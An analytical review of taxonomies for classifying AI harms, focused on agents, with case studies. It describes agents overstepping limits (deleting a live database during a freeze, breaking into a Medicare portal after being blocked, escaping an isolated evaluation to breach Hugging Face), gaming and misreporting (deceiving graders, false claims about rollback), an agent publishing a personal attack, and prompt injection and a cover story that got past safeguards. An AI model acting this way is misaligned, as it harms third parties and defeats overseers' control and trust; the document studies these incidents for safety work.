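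Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues (2026) argue in *ASTRA*, a framework for AI safety in India, that by the time harm appears in use, design decisions have probably already created the conditions for it. They count something as a safety risk of the AI if an updated system could conceivably reduce it. Version 4 meets that test, but so does version 1, since an updated system could refuse to harass anyone. The test is therefore useful for identifying what a developer could fix, but it doesn't show when the cause arose.

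The difference between origin and harm may explain why 13 percent of the risks in the documents are pre-deployment but only 2 percent of the incidents are. A list of risks can include flaws that haven't yet hurt anyone, whereas an incident usually enters a database because something has visibly gone wrong. Slattery and colleagues warn that too much attention to what happens after deployment could cause people to overlook threats from development. They don't say what the right balance is, because their data don't include estimates of how likely or severe the risks are.

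### Whether other people would code the same way

Only one person coded each risk, discussing it with the team where necessary. Slattery and colleagues say that coding everything twice would have reduced errors and bias. They also haven't run a formal study of whether people outside the team can sort new risks reliably. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that its language model's classifications match the consensus of experts about as well as two experts' classifications match each other, which is reassuring only if the experts agree often.

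A proper study would have to look at each variable separately, because chance alone produces very different levels of agreement. Suppose two coders ignore the incidents and assign levels at random, each in the proportions that the AI Incident Database reports. On timing they would agree in

$$0.97^2 + 0.02^2 + 0.01^2 \approx 0.94$$

or 94 percent of cases, simply because both nearly always answer "post-deployment". On entity they would agree in only

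$$0.71^2 + 0.28^2 + 0.01^2 \approx 0.58$$

or 58 percent. Agreement of 90 percent would therefore be worse than chance for timing but quite good for entity. The sample matters too. Faked videos and scams are easy to code, and a study that consisted mostly of them could report high agreement without showing whether two people would treat version 2 alike.

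## Classifications made for AI agents

An agent can receive instructions from its operator, a web page, a tool's output or another agent, and it also sets itself smaller tasks as it works toward a goal. Several schemes made for agents therefore sort harms by where the harmful instruction or aim came from.

The practical argument for classifying harms by entry point is that different entry points need different controls. A developer can vet customers who might order harm, an operator can narrow a task or remove a permission, and a filter can check incoming text. If the aim arose in the model, someone has to retrain the model or block its actions. The entry point is also often easier to establish than what the developer wanted or what the model knew, which the 2025 division depends on. With a complete log of a run, an investigator can look for the first text that called for the harmful step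 and see how it arrived.

A little evidence suggests that protection against one source of risk doesn't carry over to others. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and ran twelve models on four of them, which cover harmful orders from users, prompt injection and misaligned goals. Agreement among the four rankings of the models was only 0.10, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings). But the benchmarks also differ in realism and scoring, which may explain some of the disagreement.

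### Malicious use, faulty delegation and self-originated goals

The simplest of these classifications has three classes. In malicious use, the operator wants the harm. In faulty delegation, a well-meaning operator gives the agent a vague, mistaken or overly broad task, or too much access. In the third class, self-originated goals, the agent adopts a final or intermediate aim that nobody gave it.

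Chocron and colleagues describe all three in different terms. Some operators deliberately use agents for fraud or harassment. Others deploy them with overly broad objectives, faulty stopping conditions or misconfigured tools. Over longer tasks, agents may "derive intermediate goals their operators never specified". Chocron and colleagues place these on a range from unintentional to intentional harm, but their own taxonomy divides the cases differently.

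Earlier papers made some of the same distinctions. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) lists malicious use and overreliance on agents for complex, high-stakes tasks. Overreliance is close to faulty delegation, but the mistake may be delegating the task at all. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) distinguishes only between misuse and error, and its errors include false model outputs, faulty tool use and ordinary software bugs. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) points out that misuse requires a kind of alignment, because the agent has to serve its user's bad ends. It predicts that most users will mean well, and argues that misalignment with them can do more systematic and pervasive harm. But it also counts reckless and negligent use as misuse, which puts some careless operators in the same class as criminals.

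Faulty delegation is hard to distinguish from self-originated goals. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) describes an AI research assistant that faced a strict time limit and tried to rewrite the code to remove it. The paper presents this as an example of what agents do when users define their goals poorly, but it is equally true that the agent gave itself the goal of removing the limit. Agents also adopt intermediate goals as a normal part of planning, such as reading an error log before fixing a bug, so without some restriction the class of self-originated goals would include almost everything agents do.

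One workable test is to check whether a clearer instruction would have prevented the harm. Suppose the assistant tries to remove the time limit in 8 of 20 runs. If adding "do not change the time limit" reduces this to none, the original instruction was at fault. If the assistant still does it in 7 runs, better delegation won't fix the problem. The test needs several runs because agents can respond differently to the same prompt. It works in a laboratory, but an investigator often can't repeat a real incident under the same conditions.

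### User, environment or agent

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) sorts unsafe behaviour by whether it originates with the user, the environment or the agent. The paper uses these categories to train a guard model, a second model that watches an agent and blocks unsafe actions before they happen. User-originated risks begin with a harmful objective, which the user may disguise as ordinary business. Environment-originated risks begin with unsafe objectives in things the agent reads, such as e-mails, files and tool outputs. Agent-originated risks arise when nobody means any harm but the agent handles an ambiguous, incomplete or imperfect instruction unsafely.

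In one example from Xiong and colleagues, an agent sets up graphics software that depends on a particular version of a driver. Later the user wants to train a model on the same machine, and the agent plans to install a newer driver, which would break the earlier setup. The user hasn't mentioned the conflict and may not know about it. Xiong and colleagues expect the agent to notice it, so they would call this case agent-originated.

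Most of what the three-way sort classes as faulty delegation therefore counts as the agent's failure. This makes sense for a guard model, which can stop an agent but can't make an operator write better instructions. It is less suitable for deciding who should pay for the damage, because it doesn't record operators' carelessness. The scheme also leaves out goals that an agent forms on its own. The typical agent failures it lists are all errors: overlooked dependencies, overly literal readings, wrong assumptions and inefficient plans.

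Xiong and colleagues choose the type of risk first and then simulate a run that contains it, so they know the origin of every example. An investigator who has only the log of a real run must work out the origin from that log.

Chocron and colleagues start with the operator's intent. If the operator is benign, they ask whether the agent misinterpreted or overoptimized its goal, the operator misspecified or misconfigured the task, or something in the environment redirected the agent. For example, a misconfigured agent that monitors prices might overwhelm another company's service with requests. If the operator is malicious, they classify the harm by its target instead, such as computer systems, individuals, groups or other AI systems. Asking about the source again would add little once an investigator knows that the operator wanted the harm.

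The taxonomy emphasizes the operator because Chocron and colleagues want to trace a harmful agent to the account behind it, which is much harder if the operator is trying to hide. If a criminal hijacks an agent, its operator has no reason to hide, so the taxonomy classifies the harm as unintentional even though the criminal intended it.

Some harms have no entry point, such as those that occur when an agent loses a safety instruction. Li and colleagues describe how this can happen when the agent's context, the text it can take into account at one time, fills up. Software then summarizes the earlier part, and the summary may leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting", so the agent goes on without asking for confirmation. Li and colleagues put this under memory and state risks, one of their ten categories, along with false memories planted by attackers.

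### Separate labels for source, behaviour and damage

*AgentDoG* labels each unsafe run by where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what damage could follow. Suppose an agent reads a web page and follows a hidden instruction to post customers' addresses online. The source is the environment, the failure is unauthorized disclosure and the damage is to privacy. If the agent deleted the addresses instead, the source would stay the same but the other two labels would change.

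The aim is to avoid lists that put prompt injection and unauthorized access side by side, as if an incident could be only one or the other. Prompt injection is a source of risk, and unauthorized access may follow from it. Three labels are better than one, but they still leave some borderline cases. For example, the paper is inconsistent about unauthorized access, which its introduction calls a consequence and its taxonomy chapter calls a way the risk shows in the agent's behaviour.

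The source label has eight subcategories:

| Where the risk comes from | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| User input | Malicious instructions; harmful text inside an otherwise benign prompt |
| What the agent observes | Hidden instructions in outside content; wrong, outdated or incomplete information |
| Tools | Malicious tool descriptions; malicious tools; corrupted tool output |
| The agent itself | Failures of the agent or its model |

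Seven of the eight risk sources are outside the agent. The eighth includes invented facts, flawed reasoning, the wrong choice of tool and misalignment with the task. An agent that knowingly breaks a rule therefore gets the same source label as one that picks the wrong tool by mistake, though the failure label may separate them. Li and colleagues find a similar imbalance in the benchmarks they reviewed, which test external risks more than risks from within the agent. Their own categories divide internal failures more finely, distinguishing mistakes in carrying out a reasonable plan, exploitation of loopholes, and deliberate efforts to escape human oversight.

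*AgentDoG* also has no subcategory for careless operators. Its description of user input mentions ambiguous instructions, but both subcategories of user input involve malicious text. Ambiguity also appears in its list of failures, which includes acting on an incomplete instruction without asking for confirmation. Someone classifying such a case would probably have to name the agent as the source and use the failure label to hint that the instruction was unclear.

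*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's updated version, keeps the three questions but adds finer categories for particular kinds of agent. An agent that keeps its memory between sessions can carry contaminated information from one to the next. A coding agent can pick up instructions from a file in a code repository, or install a compromised software package. These are new entry points, and any fixed list of sources will miss those that appear later. Results for different kinds of agent can still be compared on the three main questions.

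Each unsafe run in the benchmark behind *AgentDoG 1.5* gets only one main label per question. If a vague task and a poisoned file both contributed to the harm, the source label can record only one of them.

### Failures as users describe them

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) studies agentic delegation failures from the perspective of the person who delegates. In these failures, an agent departs from its user's expectations about how to carry out a task, which can happen even when it finishes the task. For example, the agent might overstep its authority, misreport what it did, or use up time and money without making progress.

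The MANDATE taxonomy draws on a collection of 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. The first author read posts until she had 15 failures from each community, and the team built a first list of categories from these 120. A language model then searched larger samples for failures that the list didn't cover, and the first author checked its suggestions. This added six categories, for a total of 23 in seven groups.

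A classifier built on a language model found failures in 4,367 of the posts. To test it, two of the researchers separately labelled 95 posts. Their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.71, somewhat lower than in Wang and colleagues' study of incidents. Judged against the labels the two settled on after resolving their disagreements, 95 percent of the classifier's labels were correct on average, and it found 66 percent of the labels that it should have. The 66 percent may be too high, because the classifier had already flagged 70 of the 95 posts, leaving few in which it could have missed a failure entirely.

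To estimate how common each failure is, Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users about concrete scenarios rather than relying on the posts, since people are more likely to write about unusual or infuriating experiences. Running on without making progress was among the agent failures users met most often, and it had the least research. Exposure of sensitive information was the failure the fewest users had met, yet it is one of only three categories with an established research community. Users also rated the more severe failures as harder to notice, which is a reason not to rely on their reports alone.

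MANDATE is more useful for designing agents than for finding the source of a harm, because a user's report that an agent exceeded its task may not show whether the instruction was vague or the agent ignored a clear one. The taxonomy also leaves out victims who aren't users. In version 2 of the retention example, the company might be pleased that cancellations fell and report no problem, while the customers who were harmed never delegated anything.

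### Five classes from six security agencies

On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced joint guidance for organizations that build or use agents. Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published the guidance. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), as it is titled, sets out five classes of risk and gives a scenario for each.

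| Class | What it covers | The agencies' scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a procurement agent's rights to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | Insecure components and set-up | The system checks permissions only at start-up, so an attacker who compromises one component can reach billing and refunds |
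| Behaviour | An agent acts unexpectedly, causes harm or becomes exploitable | An insider asks an update agent to install a patch and also clear the firewall logs |
| Structural | Connections between agents, tools and the outside world | A small coordination flaw overloads a system, and false outputs spread from agent to agent |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell what caused an action | Several agents together make an error in approving a payment, and fragmented logs hide where it began |

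"Structural" here refers to the structure of a technical system, not to the incentives and competition that Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant, so two reports' counts of structural risks may cover different things. The guidance also uses "rogue agents" for agents that an attacker has compromised, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues used "rogue" for systems with aims of their own.

The classes overlap a good deal. The update agent that clears the firewall logs is the main example of a behaviour risk, but it does exactly what the insider asks. The insider's malice and the agent's excessive permissions explain the harm better than any fault in its behaviour. A better example of a behaviour risk is an agent that has to maximize a system's uptime and turns off security updates to avoid restarts. Accountability concerns how hard the payment error is to explain afterwards, not what caused it.

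This matters little for the agencies' purpose, because they don't give separate remedies for each class. They arrange their advice by stage, from designing an agent to operating it, and say which readers each stage mainly concerns. An operator can limit an agent's permissions without deciding whether excessive permissions are a privilege risk or a configuration risk, but anyone counting incidents by class would need stricter definitions.

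### Actions that nobody directed

A US document from October 2026 defines a category that is much closer to self-originated goals. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published it as a set of ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The document calls AI "super intelligence" (SI) because a recent executive order directs federal agencies to use that term, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

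Existing definitions roughly describe a cybersecurity incident as someone endangering a system or its information without authority, or violating security rules. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that federal definitions don't fit cases where an authorized agent causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May discussed the need for consistent terms for classifying incidents.

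NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" by three conditions:

1. One or more agents take significant actions.
2. Neither the operator nor any adversary directed those actions.
3. The actions compromise a policy, control or security measure that the operator imposed, explicitly or implicitly, to limit the task or ensure human oversight.

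The definition doesn't require damage to anyone. A near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies distinguish control incidents, where an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, where a system or information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's system without being told to. A control incident can also happen outside computer security, for example if an agent makes an unauthorized payment.

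*The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, distinguishes cases in which an agent goes beyond its task from those in which a malicious person directs an AI tool and those in which a model gives a wrong answer. In its example, a purchasing agent has permission to compare offers but not to place an order. If it orders something anyway, it has gone beyond its task, even though no intruder is involved and every login may be valid.

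Control incidents include more than cases where an agent pursues a goal of its own, because an agent can also cross a limit by misunderstanding it. Faulty delegation only sometimes counts as a control incident. If an operator orders an agent to delete a database that the operator wrongly believes is a test copy, the deletion isn't a control incident, because the operator directed it. If the operator asks for a general clean-up and the agent deletes the live database, the deletion probably is one, because keeping the live data was an implicit limit.

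Investigators may disagree about which limits were "implicit" because nobody wrote them down. After a bad result, an operator can easily believe that a limit was obvious all along. The agencies recommend instructions that state a task's scope and restrictions, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

Proving that nobody directed an action is also hard, because it means ruling out hidden instructions in everything the agent read. If the log is missing even one web page, the evidence may not settle the question. The agent's own account isn't enough either. Eurasia Review recommends separating observed behaviour from guesses about an agent's intent, and checking the agent's explanation against tool logs and network records.

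### Six versions, five classifications

The second column of this table uses the three-way sort. The next three columns follow Xiong and colleagues, Chocron and colleagues, and the source label of *AgentDoG*, in that order.

| Version | Three-way sort | User, environment or agent | Operator's intent, then what failed | Source label | Control incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The operator orders harassment | Malicious use | User | Malicious operator | User input | No |
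| 2. The operator sets a target and no limits | Faulty delegation | Agent | Benign; agent or operator | The agent itself | Arguably |
| 3. An outsider hides an instruction in an e-mail | None, or malicious use on a wide reading | Environment | Benign; environment | What the agent observes | No |
| 4. The agent breaks a rule it has registered | Self-originated goal, on a wide reading | Agent | Benign; agent | The agent itself | Yes |
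| 5. The agent sends a reminder to a bereaved customer | None | Agent, on a loose reading | Benign; nothing clearly failed | What the agent observes | No |
| 6. Thirty companies send three messages each | None | None | None | None | No |

Version 2 is the main test of the three-way sort, which correctly classifies it as faulty delegation because the company gave the agent a target but forgot the limits. That label also makes the remedy clear. Under the other schemes, the fault tends to lie more with the agent. Chocron and colleagues, whose example this originally was, seem to treat it as an agent overoptimizing its goal. It counts as a control incident only if the company had an implicit rule against harassment, and most companies would say they did.

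Version 4 is the clearest control incident, because the agent broke an explicit rule and nobody told it to. It fits the class of self-originated goals less neatly, because the company gave the agent the goal of reducing cancellations. The agent itself chose to pursue that goal by forbidden means, so Version 4 belongs in the class only if that choice counts as a goal.

*AgentDoG*'s category of incomplete information fits version 5 surprisingly well, and it requires neither an attacker nor a careless operator. The three-way sort has no category for this case unless letting an agent send reminders at all counts as faulty delegation.

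None of the five classifications covers version 6, because each is based on what one agent or one operator's agents did, and no company's records would contain anything wrong. Version 6 also doesn't fit the six security agencies' structural class, because the thirty companies' agents aren't connected to each other and only write to the same person.

### Why the environment becomes a source

Sorting harms by people's intentions and the agent's aims does not quite cover prompt injection, as in version 3, because the harm comes from an outsider, even if the operator delegated sensibly and the agent had no aim of its own.

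Adding the environment as a source of risk solves part of the problem because it leads to the right controls. The six security agencies recommend filtering injected text, setting a clear priority order for instructions and considering how much to trust each data source. None of these requires knowing who the attacker is. Checking sources also helps against harmless-looking errors, such as an outdated price list, which reach an agent the same way as injected text.

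The way an instruction enters an agent doesn't reveal anyone's intent. Suppose an employee copies a customer's e-mail into the agent's instructions without noticing the malicious text hidden in it. *AgentDoG* classifies this as user input, the same broad class it uses for deliberate orders to do harm, even though the employee was tricked. The subcategories separate the two cases, but statistics that use only the four main headings would not. It would be safer to record both how each injected instruction reached the agent and who wanted the result.

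The US agencies' definition treats an action that results from prompt injection as instructed, so the action isn't the primary cause of a control incident. The same applies to actions by a backdoored model, which somebody has secretly prepared to misbehave on a certain trigger. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* interprets the definition as depending on whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. This definition keeps the category useful for studying what agents do when nobody is attacking them.

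Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. Injected actions can still be classified to some extent, since an attack on an agent can count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. But a harassed customer can't tell whether the company's agent was attacked or broke its rules unprompted, and at first the company may not know either. The company should stop the messages and preserve the logs in both cases, so the classification can wait until someone has read the logs.

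An agent can also take actions that an injected instruction did not ask for. Suppose the hidden text in version 3 asks for fifty messages to each customer, and the agent turns off a spending limit to send them. The attacker directed the messages but not the change to the limit. Under the US definition, turning off the limit could be a control incident, although sending the messages is not. Classifying each action separately would record both, whereas a single label for the whole event would leave one out.

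*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains an example safety case for a company's coding agent. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The example divides unacceptable harms into two branches, those that involve human malice and those that don't, and places any scenario with several causes in the branch of its dominant cause. Each scenario then belongs to only one branch, so the probabilities can be added when estimating risk. According to the safety case, nobody has tested this rule on hybrid scenarios.

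Prompt injection is such a hybrid, because it needs both an attacker and an agent that can't tell data from instructions. The safety case limits harm from malice to less than 1 in 20,000. If the limit for all other harm were the same, the total would be below 1 in 10,000. If both teams of analysts included prompt injection, the total would be too high, which is safe, but it would be dangerous for each team to assume that the other had covered it. The malice branch makes that mistake easier than it should be, because its whole argument rests on a separate safety case for misuse.

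## Six agent incidents sorted under each scheme

The retention agent is invented, so its facts are clear. People who investigate real incidents have to rely on incomplete logs and companies' accounts of their own failures, and sometimes nobody can identify the operator. This section covers six incidents from 2025 and 2026 because they are unusually well documented, so they don't show how often agents do harm.

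### Espionage with Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity involving its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that tried to break into about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attempts succeeded. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group got past the model's safety features by posing as a cybersecurity firm running defensive tests. The model then carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation by itself.

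Anthropic's own Threat Intelligence team, which looks for misuse of the company's models, investigated the incident. Outsiders can't easily check the attribution to a state, but the classification requires only that the people directing the agent wanted to break into other organizations' systems.

All five classifications therefore treat the harm in this case as intended. Only the entity variable is likely to be hard to code, because a coder could reason that the agent did most of the work and must be the main cause. But Slattery and colleagues code the similar fake-news case as human and intentional, even though the chatbot may write every word.

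Under the 2025 scheme, this case is misuse whether or not the model believed the group's cover story, because a user set out to do harm that the developer didn't want. If the model fully believed the story, it was unaware of the real purpose, as with the funeral in Google DeepMind's example, and did not knowingly do harm. If it internally recognized a real attack and carried on, the case would also involve misalignment. A developer would still want to record separately that a false cover story was enough to get past the safeguards.

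### The deleted database at Replit

Jason Lemkin gave the Replit agent its task himself, as part of an experiment in "vibe coding", a loose way of making software by steering an AI system instead of planning and writing the code. Besides declaring a freeze on changes, he had told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it, according to screenshots that SFist (2025) describes. Lemkin also claimed that he had forbidden changes without permission, according to a report by The Register preserved in the AI Incident Database as *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

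In *Remediation*, an essay on what happens after AI goes wrong, Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin got his data back by trying a rollback, even though the agent had told him it was impossible. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start documentation already explained that the rollback feature covers database changes.

Most public information about the case comes from Lemkin's posts and the agent's answers to his questions. The agent wrote that it had "panicked" and called the deletion a catastrophic failure of judgment. This confession is weak evidence about why the agent acted, because a language model can write a plausible confession whether or not it is true, and this one had just been wrong about the rollback.

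Nobody suggests that Lemkin or Replit wanted the deletion, so the case is an accident in the 2019 scheme. In the 2023 scheme, organizational risk is the best-supported category, because the freeze was only an instruction and the agent could still delete live data. Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that Replit's chief executive responded by announcing automatic separation between development and live databases, which is an ordinary engineering precaution.

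The argument for rogue AI is that the agent made up data and, in Lemkin's view, tried to cover up what it had done, and deception is one of the mechanisms in that class. But the false statement about the rollback could have been an error, and language models also make up data when there is nothing to cover up, so the fake data could be an instance of that. The AI Incident Database's summary also mentions fabricated test results, which look more like an attempt to appear successful. Distinguishing these possibilities would require seeing the agent's reasoning from before the deletion.

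The same lack of evidence prevents a firm answer in the 2025 scheme. The freeze was in the agent's instructions, so the agent wasn't missing a fact about its surroundings as the joke-telling system was. If the agent still had the freeze in its context and expected to destroy live data, the case is misalignment. But software may have dropped the instruction when it condensed the context, as Li and colleagues describe, in which case the agent didn't know about the limit or, perhaps, the damage. Or the agent may have known about the freeze without realizing what its command would do. It would then have knowingly broken a rule but not knowingly caused the loss, and the 2025 definition concerns whether the agent knew of the harm.

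The AI Incident Database codes the deletion as unintentional. That is probably right for the loss of the data, since nothing suggests that the agent had a goal that an empty database would serve. It is doubtful for the breach of the freeze, so a coder who treats the breach as the harm could reasonably code it as intentional.

Under the three-way sort for agents, this incident is faulty delegation, because that class includes giving an agent too much access, and this agent had too much. The label may seem unfair to Lemkin, whose instructions were already about as clear as instructions can be. The earlier test, whether a clearer instruction would have prevented the harm, is misleading here because better wording would not have helped, but taking away the agent's power to delete would have.

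### An attack on a volunteer maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a free Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes his explanation that the project had been receiving many poor contributions from coding agents and required a human who could show that they understood any new code.

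MJ Rathbun was an agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets people run their own agents. It proposed a code change that *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) describes as a minor potential speed improvement. When the change was rejected, the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the agent defended its code, attacked him for discrimination and hypocrisy, and later apologized. The harm was to the reputation of a person who had done routine unpaid work.

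The operator later came forward anonymously. According to a follow-up post preserved by Longterm Wiki, the operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. The operator ran it on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after it published the attack.

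The classification depends almost entirely on whether the operator wanted the attack. If the operator ordered it, the case is misuse in the 2019 and 2025 schemes, malicious use in the 2023 scheme and the three-way sort, and human, intentional and post-deployment in the fourth general scheme. If the operator's account is true, no person wanted it. The account is anonymous and hard to verify, and the operator had an obvious reason to play down any involvement. Leaving the agent running for six days after the attack doesn't prove intent either, because the operator may have wanted the attack, enjoyed the attention or not been watching.

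If nobody ordered the attack, the 2019 scheme classes it as an accident, an odd word for something so personal and seemingly deliberate. In the 2023 scheme, the organizational class doesn't fit because the operator appears to have been a private person, which leaves only rogue AI. The attack fits that class only in its mechanism. The agent may have attacked a gatekeeper to get code accepted, which would resemble the power-seeking that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. But it may equally have been imitating the angry posts that rejected programmers sometimes write, with no plan to change anyone's mind.

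On this assumption, the 2025 scheme classifies the incident as misalignment. A model able to write a personal attack presumably represents internally that the attack will hurt its target, as in version 2 of the retention example. The developer's intent is harder to apply here than usual because there were several developers. It's safe to assume that none of them wants its models to attack volunteers, but a developer trying to retrain the model responsible would first have to find out whether its own model wrote the post.

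If the operator's account is accurate, the attack counts as a self-originated goal under the three-way sort, because the agent's job was to contribute code and nobody had asked for a blog post about Shambaugh. The operator also delegated badly by letting the agent publish and apparently not supervising it closely. Matplotlib requires a human in the loop, so the experiment conflicted with the project's rules from the start, and would have even if the agent had been polite.

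### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines during internal training and evaluation. It worked on the open internet without the usual safeguards of a public model. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. When the portal denied it certain information, the agent got into the server without an account or password (on 18 June in the United States, early on 19 June in Australia).

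The agent retrieved aggregate health statistics that weren't public, read parts of internal program files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It sent the message to an inbox meant for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later.

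Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor. An OpenAI spokesperson said the models had taken actions "we did not intend", and OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the unauthorized access and for its response. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent had broken no current law, and one proposal is a new offence for companies that fail to prevent such conduct.

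No person wanted the break-in, so the case counts as an accident in the 2019 scheme. It is a clearer case of misalignment than the Replit deletion because the agent had been refused access. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the portal blocked the agent and that it found a way around the blocks. Web tools often meet refusals and try another route, which would have been acceptable if the agent had found the same figures on another public page, but this does not excuse entering the server itself.

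The unauthorized access counts as intentional and caused by the AI, because the agent was looking for data and could expect to get non-public data by bypassing the blocks. Its timing is pre-deployment because the agent had no end users.

In the 2023 scheme, organizational risk and rogue AI each describe part of what happened. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they interact with the internet in unexpected ways. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), he said this had let OpenAI warn the government of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. Such monitoring would probably have shortened the long delay in June. But an alarm that goes off after an agent gets in doesn't change how the agent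 responds to a refusal, so the organizational remedy covers only part of the problem.

In the three-way sort, this incident fits most naturally under self-originated goal, since OpenAI asked for research and the agent itself added the step of entering a restricted system. But a plain instruction to use only public data might have prevented that step, in which case the harm would count as faulty delegation by the test of a clearer instruction. OpenAI also gave broad access to a model without the usual safeguards, which supports faulty delegation however the task was worded.

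### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach tested whether models could develop working attacks on software flaws. OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards to see the models' full abilities and ran the agents in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. An internal research model trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents escaped through shared software, which they also used as a message board. Between 10 and 13 July they used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's systems, and downloaded private data and four private code repositories.

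OpenAI concluded that many of the agents were trying to cheat on the evaluation by finding the answers elsewhere. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, also investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It found that the main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, more than to steal answers. In both accounts, the agents attacked Hugging Face to get a good score.

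Impossible or nearly impossible tasks appear to have been an important trigger. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, yet these tasks made up 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board. If $N$ is the number of tasks they discussed, the ratio of the two rates is

$$\frac{0.93N/198}{0.07N/700} \approx 47$$

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a task that some model had solved. This makes it unlikely that agents turned to the board at random, but it doesn't prove that the unsolved tasks were impossible, since some may only have been very hard.

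In late May an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message board and instances of disallowed internet access. On 27 June responders traced an alert to the evaluation, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. After the shared software failed in early July, OpenAI removed the agents' credentials, blocked some routes and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs the company missed and failed to act on.

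These failures are good reason to classify the incident under organizational risk in the 2023 scheme. But according to the report, agents in training also sometimes earned rewards by exploiting their surroundings when the intended tools didn't work, and this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the main model. This is proxy gaming, which Hendrycks and colleagues classify under rogue AI. Stopping the evaluation in June would probably have prevented this intrusion, but it would not have removed the trained behaviour. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news outlet, OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

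Despite the number of reports, the independent evidence is narrow. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, which worked together on the analysis, to examine only the events from 7 to 13 July, so their report can corroborate only what the agents did that week. OpenAI is the main source for the missed warnings in May and June and for what happened in training, and it had a reason to admit no more carelessness than it had to.

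It was unclear at first whether the agents knew they were doing wrong. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they may not have considered their actions cheating, and a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own analysis said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI later reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that they were quite explicit about trying to deceive the automated graders. This shows that the models knew the graders would reject what they were doing, but it doesn't show that they understood the harm to Hugging Face.

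This gap doesn't matter much for the 2025 scheme, because misalignment requires only an intrinsic reason that the designers wouldn't endorse. Training had given the agents such a reason by reinforcing attempts to use tools outside the task. OpenAI's summary also calls the actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. A mistake would require that the agents lacked some fact about their surroundings, but they knew enough about the controls to get around them.

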